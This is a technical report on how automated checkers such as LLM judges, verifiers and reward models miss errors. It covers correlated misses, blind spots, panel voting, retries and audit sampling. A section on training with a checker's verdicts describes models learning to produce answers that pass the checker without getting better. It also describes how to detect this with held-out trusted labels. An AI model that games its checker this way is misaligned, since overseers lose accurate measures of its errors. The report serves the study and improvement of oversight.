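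When checks are independent, each one divides the surviving errors by the same factor. In Han's example, the number of surviving errors instead eventually falls in proportion to *k* to the power −1.63, where *k* is the number of checks, so cutting the surviving errors to about a third requires twice as many checks.

Han has validated the theory only on synthetic data. In one test with 4,000 simulated errors and a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per error gave an estimate of 0.274, and three or more gave almost exactly 0.30. Because the simulations follow the theory's assumptions, they show that the estimation method works but don't test whether real judges' misses follow a beta distribution.

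*GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built for another purpose, allows a small test on real data. AI agents explored software interfaces with planted defects, and each agent made four runs. The first two columns below are enough to calculate the correlation, which is about 0.51 for the DeepSeek agent and 0.45 for the GLM agent. Han's formula then gives a prediction for four runs.

| Agent | Found in one run | Found in two runs | Four runs, if independent | Four runs, by Han's formula | Four runs, observed |
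|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 21.1% | 29.3% | 61% | 38% | 35.8% |
| GLM | 24.7% | 34.9% | 68% | 45% | 45.3% |

The formula does far better than the assumption of independence, but the test is limited. Four runs provide little information about the hardest defects. An agent can also miss a defect because it never opened the right screen, which can't happen to a judge that reads a whole answer.

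### The ceiling set by a blind spot

If a share *B* of the generator's errors falls in a blind spot, *M*ₖ can't drop below *B*, and the escaped error rate can't drop below

*pB*/(1 − *p* + *pB*).

If half of the outputs are wrong and 10% of the errors are in the blind spot, at least 9.1% of accepted outputs are wrong, no matter how many checks the operator adds. Han calls this a ceiling on reliability.

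A few verdicts per error aren't enough to determine the ceiling. In the example with 70% sensitivity and a correlation of 0.3, suppose we replace the beta distribution with a blind spot, so that the checker never catches 11.4% of the errors and has a 79% chance of catching each of the others on each check. The average sensitivity and the correlation stay the same, as does the share of accepted outputs that are wrong after one check (23.1%) and after two (13.3%). But after ten checks, that share is 10.2%, compared with 1.8% under the beta distribution.

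Han simulated a similar problem. In one version, the checker had no chance of catching 10% of the errors, and in the other it had a 3% chance of catching each of those errors on each check. The results looked nearly identical with five verdicts per error, and it took 50 to separate them clearly. Enough checks would catch everything in the second version, but an error with a 3% chance of detection needs 23 checks before it is more likely than not to be caught, so an operator who runs five or ten will hardly notice the difference.

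In studies of real checkers, the gains from repeated checks shrink quickly. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. GPT-5.4 mini read each paper eight times, but about 40% of the errors were not found in any reading.

They also tested GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. One reading found 54% of the errors, and further readings found almost nothing new. Two readings would have found 79% if their misses had been independent. Rewriting each proof as short self-contained parts and then checking each part found 66% in one run and 71% after several. Changing how the model read the proof seems to have helped more than repeating the same reading, although the difference between 54% and 66% is only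 about three errors.

None of this shows that any error has exactly zero chance of detection. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) pooled repeated readings of computer code to look for a limit. Returns diminished, but the curve didn't level off enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

### When further checks do harm

Requiring an output to pass several checks also gives each correct output more chances to be rejected. If a checker rejects 2% of correct outputs and these mistakes are independent, ten checks together reject about 18% of them. This wastes good work and, as with a single check, can raise the escaped error rate.

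Han illustrates this with a checker that catches 70% of errors on average but accepts only 67% of correct outputs. The correlation among misses is again 0.3, and some correct outputs pass more easily than others. The example starts with 500 correct and 500 wrong outputs, and the numbers change as follows.

| Checks | Correct outputs left | Wrong outputs left | Correct among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
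| 1 | 333 | 150 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 231 | 77 | 75.1% |
| 5 | 91 | 25 | 78.7% |
| 10 | 28 | 9 | 75.1% |
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 62.3% |

The share of correct outputs peaks at five checks and then falls. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would expect it to reach 98.2% after five checks and keep rising.

Another check helps only if it accepts the remaining correct outputs more often than the remaining wrong ones. The first check accepts 67% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. By the sixth check, most of the remaining errors are ones the checker rarely catches. That check accepts 76% of the remaining correct outputs and 78% of the remaining wrong ones, so it slightly lowers the share of accepted outputs that are correct.

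Few operators would tolerate a checker that rejects a third of all correct outputs. If it instead rejected each correct output with probability 5% at each check, the share of correct outputs would rise until about the 31st check and then fall. If the checker has a blind spot, meaning errors it can't detect, the share starts to fall sooner, because once only those errors are left, every further rejection removes a correct output.

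Huang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,000 human-graded proofs. In their preferred method, a model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof at the first flaw it finds. For GPT-5-mini, the reported scores imply that this raised *s* from about 66% to 82% and *f* from 8% to 15%. The model read each passage up to three times. If all three readings had been independent and as good as the first, *s* would have been 96%.

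Some of these apparent false rejections were probably correct. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that GPT-5-mini had rejected and human graders had passed. Ten contained critical errors that the graders had overlooked, six had minor slips, and the model's objections to the other four were unfounded. For a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were unfounded. Repeating a weak model's checks and rejecting a proof if any check reports a flaw will therefore mostly add unfounded objections.

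In security scanning, too, repetition can add more false alarms than discoveries. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) ran identical scans five times with several language models. The models found 158 known vulnerabilities, 134 of them in all five runs. They also made 161 other reports, only 22 of them in all five runs. By these counts, pooling five runs instead of using one adds at most 14% to the known vulnerabilities found and more than doubles the other reports. Some of these other reports may be real vulnerabilities, because the list of known ones comes from Snyk's own scanner.

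The operator can instead act only on findings that recur across runs. *PROBE* (2026) tested both rules with models that search code for bugs. Pooling every finding from one model's five runs located more of the known bugs than any single run did. With another model, keeping only the findings that appeared in all ten runs gave a higher share of correct findings than any single run did. For a gate, this second rule lowers *f* but also lowers *s*.

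### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel works best when its members make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote each mistake. Researchers often use a formula from survey statistics, the *effective number of votes*, to describe how far a real panel falls short of this ideal.

If *k* votes are independent and each has variance *V*, their average has variance *V*/*k*. If every pair of votes has correlation *φ*, the variance of the average is *V*(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)/*k*. The number of independent votes that would give the same variance is

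*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*φ*. With a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of judges is worth only 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine language models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their answers were checked against the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6.

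The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges would have been right about 99.98% of the time when they all agreed. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs where any judge disagreed.

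Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are judgments that many people share. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. Using one judge from each family didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a somewhat weaker average correlation, 0.21, between the errors of ten judges choosing the better of two responses. The judges were five small open models with two prompts each, and together they were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

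The effective number of votes is a poor guide to accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues warn. On the same 400 pairs, the three frontier judges were worth 1.4 votes, and their majority was right 93% of the time. The ten small judges were worth 3.75 votes, and their majority was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong. The formula describes how much random variation remains after the votes are averaged and doesn't account for how good the individual judges are.

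The measured correlation can improve while decisions get worse. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference answers on selected pairs to imitate a group of judges with a common bias. With 20% of the answers reversed, the panel appeared to be worth 6.0 votes, up from 3.4, but only 79% of the decisions were right on pairs where at least three quarters of the judges agreed. This artificial test shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

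Both studies measure agreement with reference labels, mostly based on human judgments, on tasks where a judge picks one of a few answers. They don't measure how many wrong outputs get past a checker. Their correlations also combine every kind of mistake, while Han's *ρ* covers only misses on wrong outputs. An operator therefore can't use *φ* = 0.39 in place of *ρ* in Han's formula to calculate an escaped error rate.

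Running the same judge again usually helps even less than adding another model. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same 774 cases eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91% of them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations of each item raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging reduces random variation in a judge's scores but doesn't correct its consistent mistakes.

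Getting the same verdict repeatedly doesn't show that it is right. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked panels of models to predict the winners of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. In all 31 tests where two separate runs were both unanimous, they made the same prediction. But the later run's unanimous predictions matched the real winners no more often than chance, though the sample was too small to be conclusive.

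Judges on a panel can wrongly reject the same correct outputs, just as they can miss the same errors. *HALLMARK* had three models vote on whether citations were real. The majority was right on 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations but on only 33% of 52 real ones. The real papers were unusually difficult cases, which the benchmark had at first labelled as fabricated. Adding similar judges to such a panel would probably not prevent many of the false rejections.

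### What a second checker's rejection rate shows

Suppose a second checker reads only the outputs that the first one accepted, and it rejects very few. It is tempting to conclude that few errors were left. The second checker's rejection rate follows the same kind of equation as the first one's:

*r*₂ = *e*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *e*₁)*f*₂.

Here *e*₁ is the escaped error rate after the first check, and *s*₂ is the second checker's sensitivity to errors the first one missed. A low *r*₂ can mean a low *e*₁ or a low *s*₂.

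The next table adds a second run of the earlier checker with a blind spot. The first run rejected 90 of 1,000 outputs, and the second run checks the 910 that were accepted. As before, the checker catches 90% of the errors outside its blind spot and makes no false rejections.

| Share of errors in the blind spot | Wrong after the first run | Rejected in the second run | Wrong after the second run |
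|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 9 of 910 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 5.8% | 9 of 910 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 12.1% | 9 of 910 | 11.2% |
| 70% | 26.7% | 9 of 910 | 26.0% |

The second run rejects 1% of the outputs in every case. The fall from 9% to 1% shows that the checker has found nearly all the errors it can catch, but gives no information about errors it is unable to detect.

Even without a true blind spot, an operator who uses too high a value of *s*₂ will underestimate the remaining errors. In Han's example with no false rejections, the first check accepts 650 of 1,000 outputs, and 150 of these are wrong. The second check catches 49% of these errors, so it rejects about 74 outputs. An operator who still believed that the check catches 70% of errors would infer that 105 errors had reached it and that 5.5% of the outputs it accepted were wrong, when the true figure is 13.3%.

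False rejections, by contrast, raise the estimate. The judge of customer answers accepted 902, of which 20 were wrong. If a second judge catches half of those errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct answers, it rejects about 28 answers, 18 of them correct. Its rejection rate is then 3.1%, although only 2.2% of the answers were wrong.

Confirmed errors among the second checker's rejections are more useful than its rejection rate. Suppose the first checker rejects 90 of 1,000 outputs, a different checker rejects 30 of the remaining 910, and reviewers confirm that 25 of those 30 are wrong. At least 2.7% of the outputs the first checker accepted are therefore wrong. The first checker caught at most 90 errors and missed at least 25, so its sensitivity is at most 90/115, or about 78%.

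These are limits in one direction only, because both checkers may have missed any number of other errors. An upper limit on the escaped error rate requires a minimum value for *s*₂ on the errors that got past the first checker. A sensitivity measured on an ordinary benchmark will usually be too high, because the benchmark includes easy errors of the kind the first checker has already removed.

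## Retries, training and changes in the rejection rate

Operators usually watch the rejection rate over time, and a rise looks like bad news. Suppose the judge that checks customer answers rejects 9.8% of them one month and 11% the next. The first month's rates are the same as before: *p* = 10%, *s* = 80%, *f* = 2% and *e* = 2.2%. A change in *p*, *s* or *f* could have caused the rise, as the table shows for 1,000 answers.

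| | Wrong answers | Errors caught | False rejections | Errors missed | Escaped error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 100 | 80 | 18 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Worse outputs (*p* = 11.5%) | 115 | 92 | 18 | 23 | 2.6% |
| Sharper checker (*s* = 92%) | 100 | 92 | 18 | 8 | 0.9% |
| Fussier checker (*f* = 3.3%) | 100 | 80 | 30 | 20 | 2.2% |

The checker rejects 110 answers in each of the last three rows, but the effect on customers differs. They receive more errors if the outputs got worse, less than half as many if the checker got better at catching errors, and the same number if it only started rejecting more correct answers. An operator therefore can't interpret a rise in the rejection rate without knowing its cause.

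A steady rejection rate is not reassuring either. If *p* doubled to 20% while *s* fell to 41%, the judge would still reject 9.8% of answers, but 13% of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

The rise could also be due to chance, which can easily move the rate by about one point in a log of 1,000 answers. With 10,000 answers a month, chance is an unlikely explanation.

An operator who has kept the first month's answers can run the current checker on them. If it now rejects 11% of those too, the checker has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated the model behind it. If it still rejects 9.8%, the answers have changed. The operator can also read a sample of the rejected answers. Of these, 27% would be correct if the checker had started rejecting more correct answers, compared with 16% if the outputs had got worse or the checker had started catching more errors. Together, the two tests identify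 the cause if only one of the three rates has changed.

New outputs can change *s* and *f* as well as *p*, as in the earlier example of a generator upgrade. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) compared 19 reward models, which score answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. With a fixed passing score, 16 of the 19 passed more of the wrong answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than from one with 8 billion. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate passing score for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger model's answers seem to have received higher scores whether they were right or wrong. A new generator can therefore lower both *s* and *f* if the passing score is fixed, which makes the rejection rate fall further than it would from the improvement in the answers alone.

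### Defects found and defects left

Software testers face the same ambiguity when they compare parts of a program. Glenford Myers, who wrote an early textbook on testing, taught that the more errors testers have found in a section of code, the more they should expect to remain there. DevelopSense, a site about software testing, describes Myers's view that some parts of a program are far more problematic than others, but warns against treating such clusters as a complete solution.

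Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, found nearly the opposite in two releases of a telephone-switching system. In one, 93% of the faults that testers found before release were in modules (separate units of code) that had no known faults afterwards; in the other, 77% were. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, a 1999 summary of this work, concludes that a high density of faults before release is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor quality.

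The 93% is weaker evidence than it looks. In that release, a tenth of the modules, with 12% of the code, contained every later fault. The other modules, with 88% of the code, would have contained roughly 88% of the early faults even if early and later faults were unrelated.

Two later studies supported Myers. Andersson and Runeson's *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (2007) repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić's *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (2013) repeated it on five releases of a mobile-network product. Modules without later faults contained 13% to 36% of the early faults in the three projects and 2% to 26% in the five releases. In each of the five releases, this was less than those modules' share of the code, so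 modules with few early faults tended to have no later faults. However, the second study counted as later faults only those found in tests at customers' sites, before the product went into operation.

Both patterns can follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose testing finds 80% of the faults in every module. Testers then find 80 faults and leave 20 in a module that has 100, and they find 8 and leave 2 in a module that has 10, as Myers's rule predicts. Now suppose two modules have 50 faults each, but testers find 90% of them in the first and 20% in the second. They find 45 faults and leave 5 in the first module, and they find 10 and leave 40 in the second.

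Myers's rule therefore works when modules differ mainly in how many faults they contain, which corresponds to *p*. It fails when they differ mainly in how thoroughly people tested them, which corresponds to *s*.

Neither Fenton and Ohlsson nor Andersson and Runeson had data on testing effort, so nobody has confirmed this explanation for their results. But Galinac Grbac and colleagues describe a project, studied by another research team, that fits the explanation. In that project, the 38% of modules that had seemed least fault-prone in testing produced 94% of the faults in the field. The same developers used the same tools on their next project, which didn't show this pattern. The researchers attributed the difference to how much review and testing each project received.

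Comparing rejection rates between teams or types of task raises the same problem. If a judge rejects 15% of legal answers and 5% of medical ones, the legal answers may be worse, or the judge may be better at detecting legal errors than medical ones.

### Rejecting more without judging better

New instructions can make a judge reject more outputs without making it better at telling right from wrong. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five language models more than 1,400 short programs, half correct and half with a known bug, and asked whether each met its written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain any "no" and correct the program.

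The models often rejected correct programs, and the longer prompts led to more wrong verdicts. An operator who asked a judge for explanations could see the rejection rate rise and wrongly conclude that the code had got worse. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

The amount of work a judge reviews at once can have a similar effect. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026), six models reviewed an agent's planned actions in batches of one to eight. Each faulty batch was paired with a sound one that differed in only one action. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B in a simulated shop. The last two columns assume that a tenth of the batches are faulty.

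| Actions per batch | Faulty batches rejected (*s*) | Sound batches rejected (*f*) | Rejection rate | Escaped error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 19% | 25% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 97% | 94% | 94% | 4.9% |

With the larger batches, the judge catches more faults, but a larger share of what it accepts is faulty because it accepts hardly any sound batches. All six models were best at telling sound batches from faulty ones when they reviewed one or two actions at a time. Much of the decline in this ability with larger batches came from missing information, since a judge that reviews eight actions before any of them has happened doesn't have the results of the earlier ones.

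### Retrying until the checker accepts

When the checker rejects an output, many AI systems ask the generator to try again. Retrying changes which outputs the checker accepts, even if the generator and checker stay the same.

Suppose a company has 500 easy tasks, which its generator gets wrong 10% of the time, and 500 hard tasks, which it gets wrong 90% of the time. The checker catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. If the company tries each task once and discards the rejected answers, it accepts 600 answers, of which 100 (16.7%) are wrong. If it retries each task until the checker accepts an answer, it accepts 1,000 answers, of which 332 (33.2%) are wrong.

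Under both policies, 2.2% of accepted answers on easy tasks and 64.3% on hard tasks are wrong, whether the checker accepts the first attempt or the tenth. But retrying increases the share of accepted answers that come from hard tasks. When the company discards rejects, it drops most of the hard tasks, so they account for only 140 of the 600 accepted answers. When it retries, they account for 500 of the 1,000.

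| Round | Attempts | Share rejected | Wrong among those accepted in this round | Wrong among all accepted so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 400 | 65.6% | 47.7% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 262 | 71.2% | 61.9% | 26.1% |
| All rounds, without limit | 2,329 | 57.1% | 33.2% | 33.2% |

The rejection rate rises with each round because the remaining tasks are mostly hard. The formula for *e* still works if the operator counts every attempt. The rejection rate is then 57.1%, which gives an escaped error rate of 33.2%. Counting only first attempts gives a rejection rate of 40% and an escaped error rate of only 16.7%. If the log records only the final outcome of each task, it contains no rejections.

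Retrying may still be worthwhile. Compared with a single attempt, it gives the company 168 more correct answers and 232 more wrong ones. The second round adds 72 correct answers and 66 wrong ones, and the third adds 29 correct and 47 wrong. If a wrong answer costs as much as a correct one earns, the company should stop after two rounds. Stopping also saves computing time. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that tasks with low pass rates produce longer outputs, so each attempt at them takes more computing time.

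In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write up to 200 programs for each task, stopping at the first one that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. They then checked that program with a much larger set of tests. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts allowed, because models solved the easy tasks within a few tries and later attempts went to harder ones. The share rose steeply for some models and slowly for others, and the researchers couldn't explain why. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared.

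They also concluded that many weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however often they retried. Iyengar gives an exact formula for this limit. In this report's notation, the probability that a task ends with a correct answer within *N* attempts is

(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*ᴺ),

where *e* and *r* are the rates for that particular task. For the hard tasks in the example, the probability is 10% with one attempt and 29% with five, and it can never exceed 36%.

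The limit applies to each task separately. Lu and colleagues use verifier gain as a bound on what unlimited retries can add. In the example, the gain for all tasks together is 33 points, but retrying raises accuracy by only 17 points.

Real tasks can vary in difficulty as much as those in the example. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B solved the average problem in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

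Two findings about coding models seem to conflict because they concern different rates. Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes the ordinary tests is more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it, which is a finding about *e*. Using their data, Iyengar found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass. That share is the miss rate, 1 − *s*, and it rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Suppose the weak model is wrong 90% of the time and the strong one 10%. With those miss rates and no false rejections, 11.9% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3.3% of the strong model's.

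### Stricter checkers and repeated mistakes

An operator can combine retries with a stricter checker. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that score each answer, where the operator sets the minimum score for acceptance. Raising the minimum increases the average number of attempts per task, which is 1/(1 − *r*), and usually makes the accepted answers more accurate.

Dorner and colleagues proved that you generally can't predict results with a high minimum score from results with a low one. When the minimum is low, accuracy depends on whether the judge gives its lowest scores to wrong answers, but when it is high, accuracy depends on how often wrong answers get top scores. A judge can be good at one and bad at the other. In one test, two judges of different sizes checked a small model's answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The system was equally accurate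 with either judge when it made few attempts, but accuracy differed when it made more. A trial with few retries is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a system will be with many.

Retries also reduce the harm from false rejections, because the generator gets another chance to produce a correct answer that the checker accepts. Iyengar examined a coding agent with a judge that checked its work. With one attempt per problem, the judge lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting some correct solutions. Filtering became worthwhile with several attempts, and Iyengar's planning method chose a stricter threshold from four attempts onwards.

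This remedy fails if the checker keeps rejecting correct answers to the same task for the same reason. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured how strongly a checker's errors cluster by task. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 mathematics prompts eight times, and rule-based checkers compared the answers with an answer key. Errors on answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for the effective number of votes, eight attempts carry as much information about the checker's error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

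Errors clustered strongly when the answer contained a square root or a fraction, but hardly at all when it contained a unit of measurement. A checker that misreads one way of writing a fraction will probably misread it again on the next attempt. But Xin didn't separate the effect of repeated misreading from that of prompt difficulty. Hard prompts could produce more checking errors across all eight attempts even if the errors were otherwise independent.

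Either way, an operator shouldn't treat repeated attempts at the same task as independent evidence. If the same correlation held elsewhere, 8,000 attempts at 1,000 tasks would give an estimate of the checker's error rate about as precise as one from 1,700 independent attempts. An operator who ignored this would report a margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

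Developers also use a checker's verdicts to train the model that writes the answers. The checker accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones.

Dorner and colleagues proved that, in an idealized case, this kind of training has the same limit as retrying. The training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the best possible trained model produces the same mix of answers as the original model would if it retried until the checker accepted an answer. The next table applies this result to the 1,000 tasks above.

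| | Before training | At the limit of training |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming error rate | 50% | 33.2% |
| Rejection rate | 40% | 0% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 0% |
| Escaped error rate | 16.7% | 33.2% |

After training, the model makes fewer errors, but the checker accepts all of them, so its sensitivity falls from 80% to zero even though the checker itself hasn't changed. Accepted answers are now twice as likely to be wrong, but an operator who saw only the rejection rate would think the model had become perfect.

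The proof assumes that the checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer and that training reaches the best result for every task. Real training stops before that point, and what a model learns from one task affects its work on others. The result is therefore better read as a warning about the direction of change than as a forecast.

Before that limit, acceptance can rise because the answers improve or because they become more likely to pass the checker without improving. Suppose training cuts the rejection rate in the example from 40% to 20%. The table shows what each explanation would mean for 1,000 answers.

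| | Wrong | Rejected | Wrong but accepted | Escaped error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 400 | 100 | 16.7% |
| Better work (*s* stays at 80%) | 250 | 200 | 50 | 6.3% |
| Work that suits the checker (*s* falls to 40%) | 500 | 200 | 300 | 37.5% |

The outcome depends partly on the kind of mistakes the checker makes. Among the studies Xin describes, Plesner and colleagues found that adding random errors to up to 15% of the verdicts lowered accuracy by less than two points. Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could make training stall or collapse, and that the pattern of errors mattered more than their overall rate. A likely reason is that random misses don't favor any particular mistake, whereas training can make one kind of mistake more common if the checker consistently accepts it.

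In a theoretical model by Rad and colleagues, which Xin also describes, the direction of learning depends on whether the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones (*s* > *f*).

Some developers train another model on the accepted answers. Stroebl and colleagues point out that any wrong answers the checker missed then enter the training data labelled as correct. They suspect this limits how much a weak model with an imperfect checker can help train a good one, but they didn't test it.

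Rejections can also rise when a model's answers improve. Xin cites evidence that rule-based checkers reject more correct answers from stronger models, which write them in more varied forms. A developer who relied on the rejection rate might abandon training that was working.

The developer can test whether a model's work has improved or only come to suit the checker by giving each new version a fixed set of tasks that have trusted answers and are kept out of training. The checker judges the model's answers as usual, and the developer also grades them against the trusted answers. The work has improved if correctness rises along with acceptance, but if only acceptance rises, the answers have come to suit the checker. With 200 such tasks, the two explanations in the table would produce about 50 and 100 wrong answers, a difference far too large to be chance.

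Each test of the checker needs new answers from the model, because the checker might still catch 80% of the errors in answers from before the training but only 40% of the errors in current ones. The trusted labels have to come from a source other than the checker, or they will contain the same mistakes. For open-ended work with no answer key, people have to grade the new answers by the same standard every time.

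The set becomes less useful if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions of a model. They will tend to pick versions that happen to do well on those tasks, so the measured error rate will be lower than the error rate on other work.

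## Measuring misses with trusted labels

The most direct way to learn how many accepted outputs are wrong is to have someone reliable check a random sample of them. This *audit sample* measures the escaped error rate, *e*, without assuming anything about the checker's sensitivity or the errors it shares with the generator.

### Auditing accepted outputs

Suppose the company that answers customers' questions handles 100,000 of them in a year, at the same rates as before. The judge accepts 90,200 answers. Experts read a random 300 of these and find 7 wrong, or 2.3%. The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is

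*e* ± 1.96√(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*),

which runs from 0.6% to 4.0% here. It is unreliable when a sample contains only a few errors, and a standard replacement, the Wilson interval, gives 1.1% to 4.7%. The total number of accepted answers hardly matters. A sample of 300 would be about as informative if the company had sent out nine million.

If the experts find no errors in *n* answers, *e* is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. For 300 answers, that limit is 1%. If they find one error in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%. To show that *e* is below 0.1%, they would need to read 3,000 answers without finding an error. These limits assume that the experts catch every error.

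Many teams review only the rejected outputs, often because users dispute them. This measures the checker's precision, the share of its rejections that are real errors, but not its misses. In the earlier cases that shared a log of 98 rejections, the checker that let through 2.2% errors had 80 real errors among its rejections. The one that let through 23.9% had 84, so a reviewer who read every rejection would slightly prefer the worse checker.

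Combining the two kinds of review gives an estimate of sensitivity. If 82% of the year's 9,800 rejections are real errors, the judge caught about 8,000. Based on the audit, the judge missed an estimated 1,000 to 4,300 more, so *s* is between 65% and 89%. The range is wide because the audit estimate comes from only seven errors.

### Correcting the rejection rate with a calibration set

The indirect method measures the checker instead of its accepted outputs. The operator runs the checker on a *calibration set* of outputs with trusted labels, estimates *s* and *f*, and uses them to correct the rejection rate with the Rogan-Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues give an interval for the result that allows for uncertainty in all three inputs. In the present notation, with *n* outputs in the log and *W* wrong and *C* correct outputs in the calibration set, the variance of the estimated *p* is

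[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*W* + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*C*]/(*s* − *f*)².

A long log makes the first term negligible, but only more labels shrink the other two. Lee and colleagues also add one success and one failure to each calibration count, which makes the interval more accurate for small sets. If the judge rejects 80 of 100 wrong answers and 2 of 100 correct ones, their interval for *p* runs from about 5% to 13%, even with a log of 100,000.

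Most of that uncertainty comes from *f*, since 90% of the answers are correct and the judge wrongly rejected only two in the calibration set. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend an uneven split of the labels. When *s* is high and *f* is low, the interval is shortest at about

*W*/*C* = (*r*/(1 − *r*))√((1 − *s*)/*f*).

They suggest first labelling about ten outputs of each kind to roughly estimate the values on the right-hand side. For this judge, the ratio of wrong to correct answers is 0.34, so 200 labels should cover 51 wrong answers and 149 correct ones.

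This split is best for estimating *p*, but an operator usually wants *e*, which also depends on the miss rate. The table gives approximate standard errors for both, in percentage points, with 200 labels.

| What the 200 labels cover | Error in *p* | Error in *e* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong and 100 correct answers | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 51 wrong and 149 correct answers | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| A random sample of all answers (about 20 wrong) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
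| A random sample of accepted answers | – | 1.0 |

The recommended split improves the estimate of *p* but worsens the estimate of *e*. The best split for *e* is about three wrong answers to every two correct ones.

The first two rows look better than the audit in the last row, but they apply only if the operator already has the wrong answers. Finding 100 wrong answers by random labelling would take about 1,000 labels. Using that many labels on accepted answers would reduce the error in *e* to 0.5 points. Taking the wrong answers from the judge's own rejections would not help, because the judge has already rejected all of them and its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

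### How many labels a judge can save

An operator with trusted labels could also estimate *p* without the judge, using the share of wrong outputs in a random sample. Lee and colleagues compared this with using the same number of labels to calibrate a judge. If *s* and 1 − *f* are equal, both must be at least 85% for calibration to give the better estimate when half of the outputs are wrong, and at least about 93% when a tenth are wrong.

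Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, and none met this condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much cheaper GPT-4.1-mini met it. Human votes are partly a matter of taste, so a low score on Chatbot Arena doesn't mean a judge would be bad at finding factual errors.

Other methods use the same labels more efficiently. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the judge's rejection rate and adjusts it by the judge's average error on a labelled random sample. Suppose 24 of 200 sampled answers are wrong and the judge rejects 22 of the 200. Its rejection rate on the sample is one percentage point too low, so a rejection rate of 9.8% in the log becomes an estimate of 10.8% for *p*. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts according to how well they predict the labels.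 If they have no predictive value, the weight falls to zero and the estimate uses only the labels.

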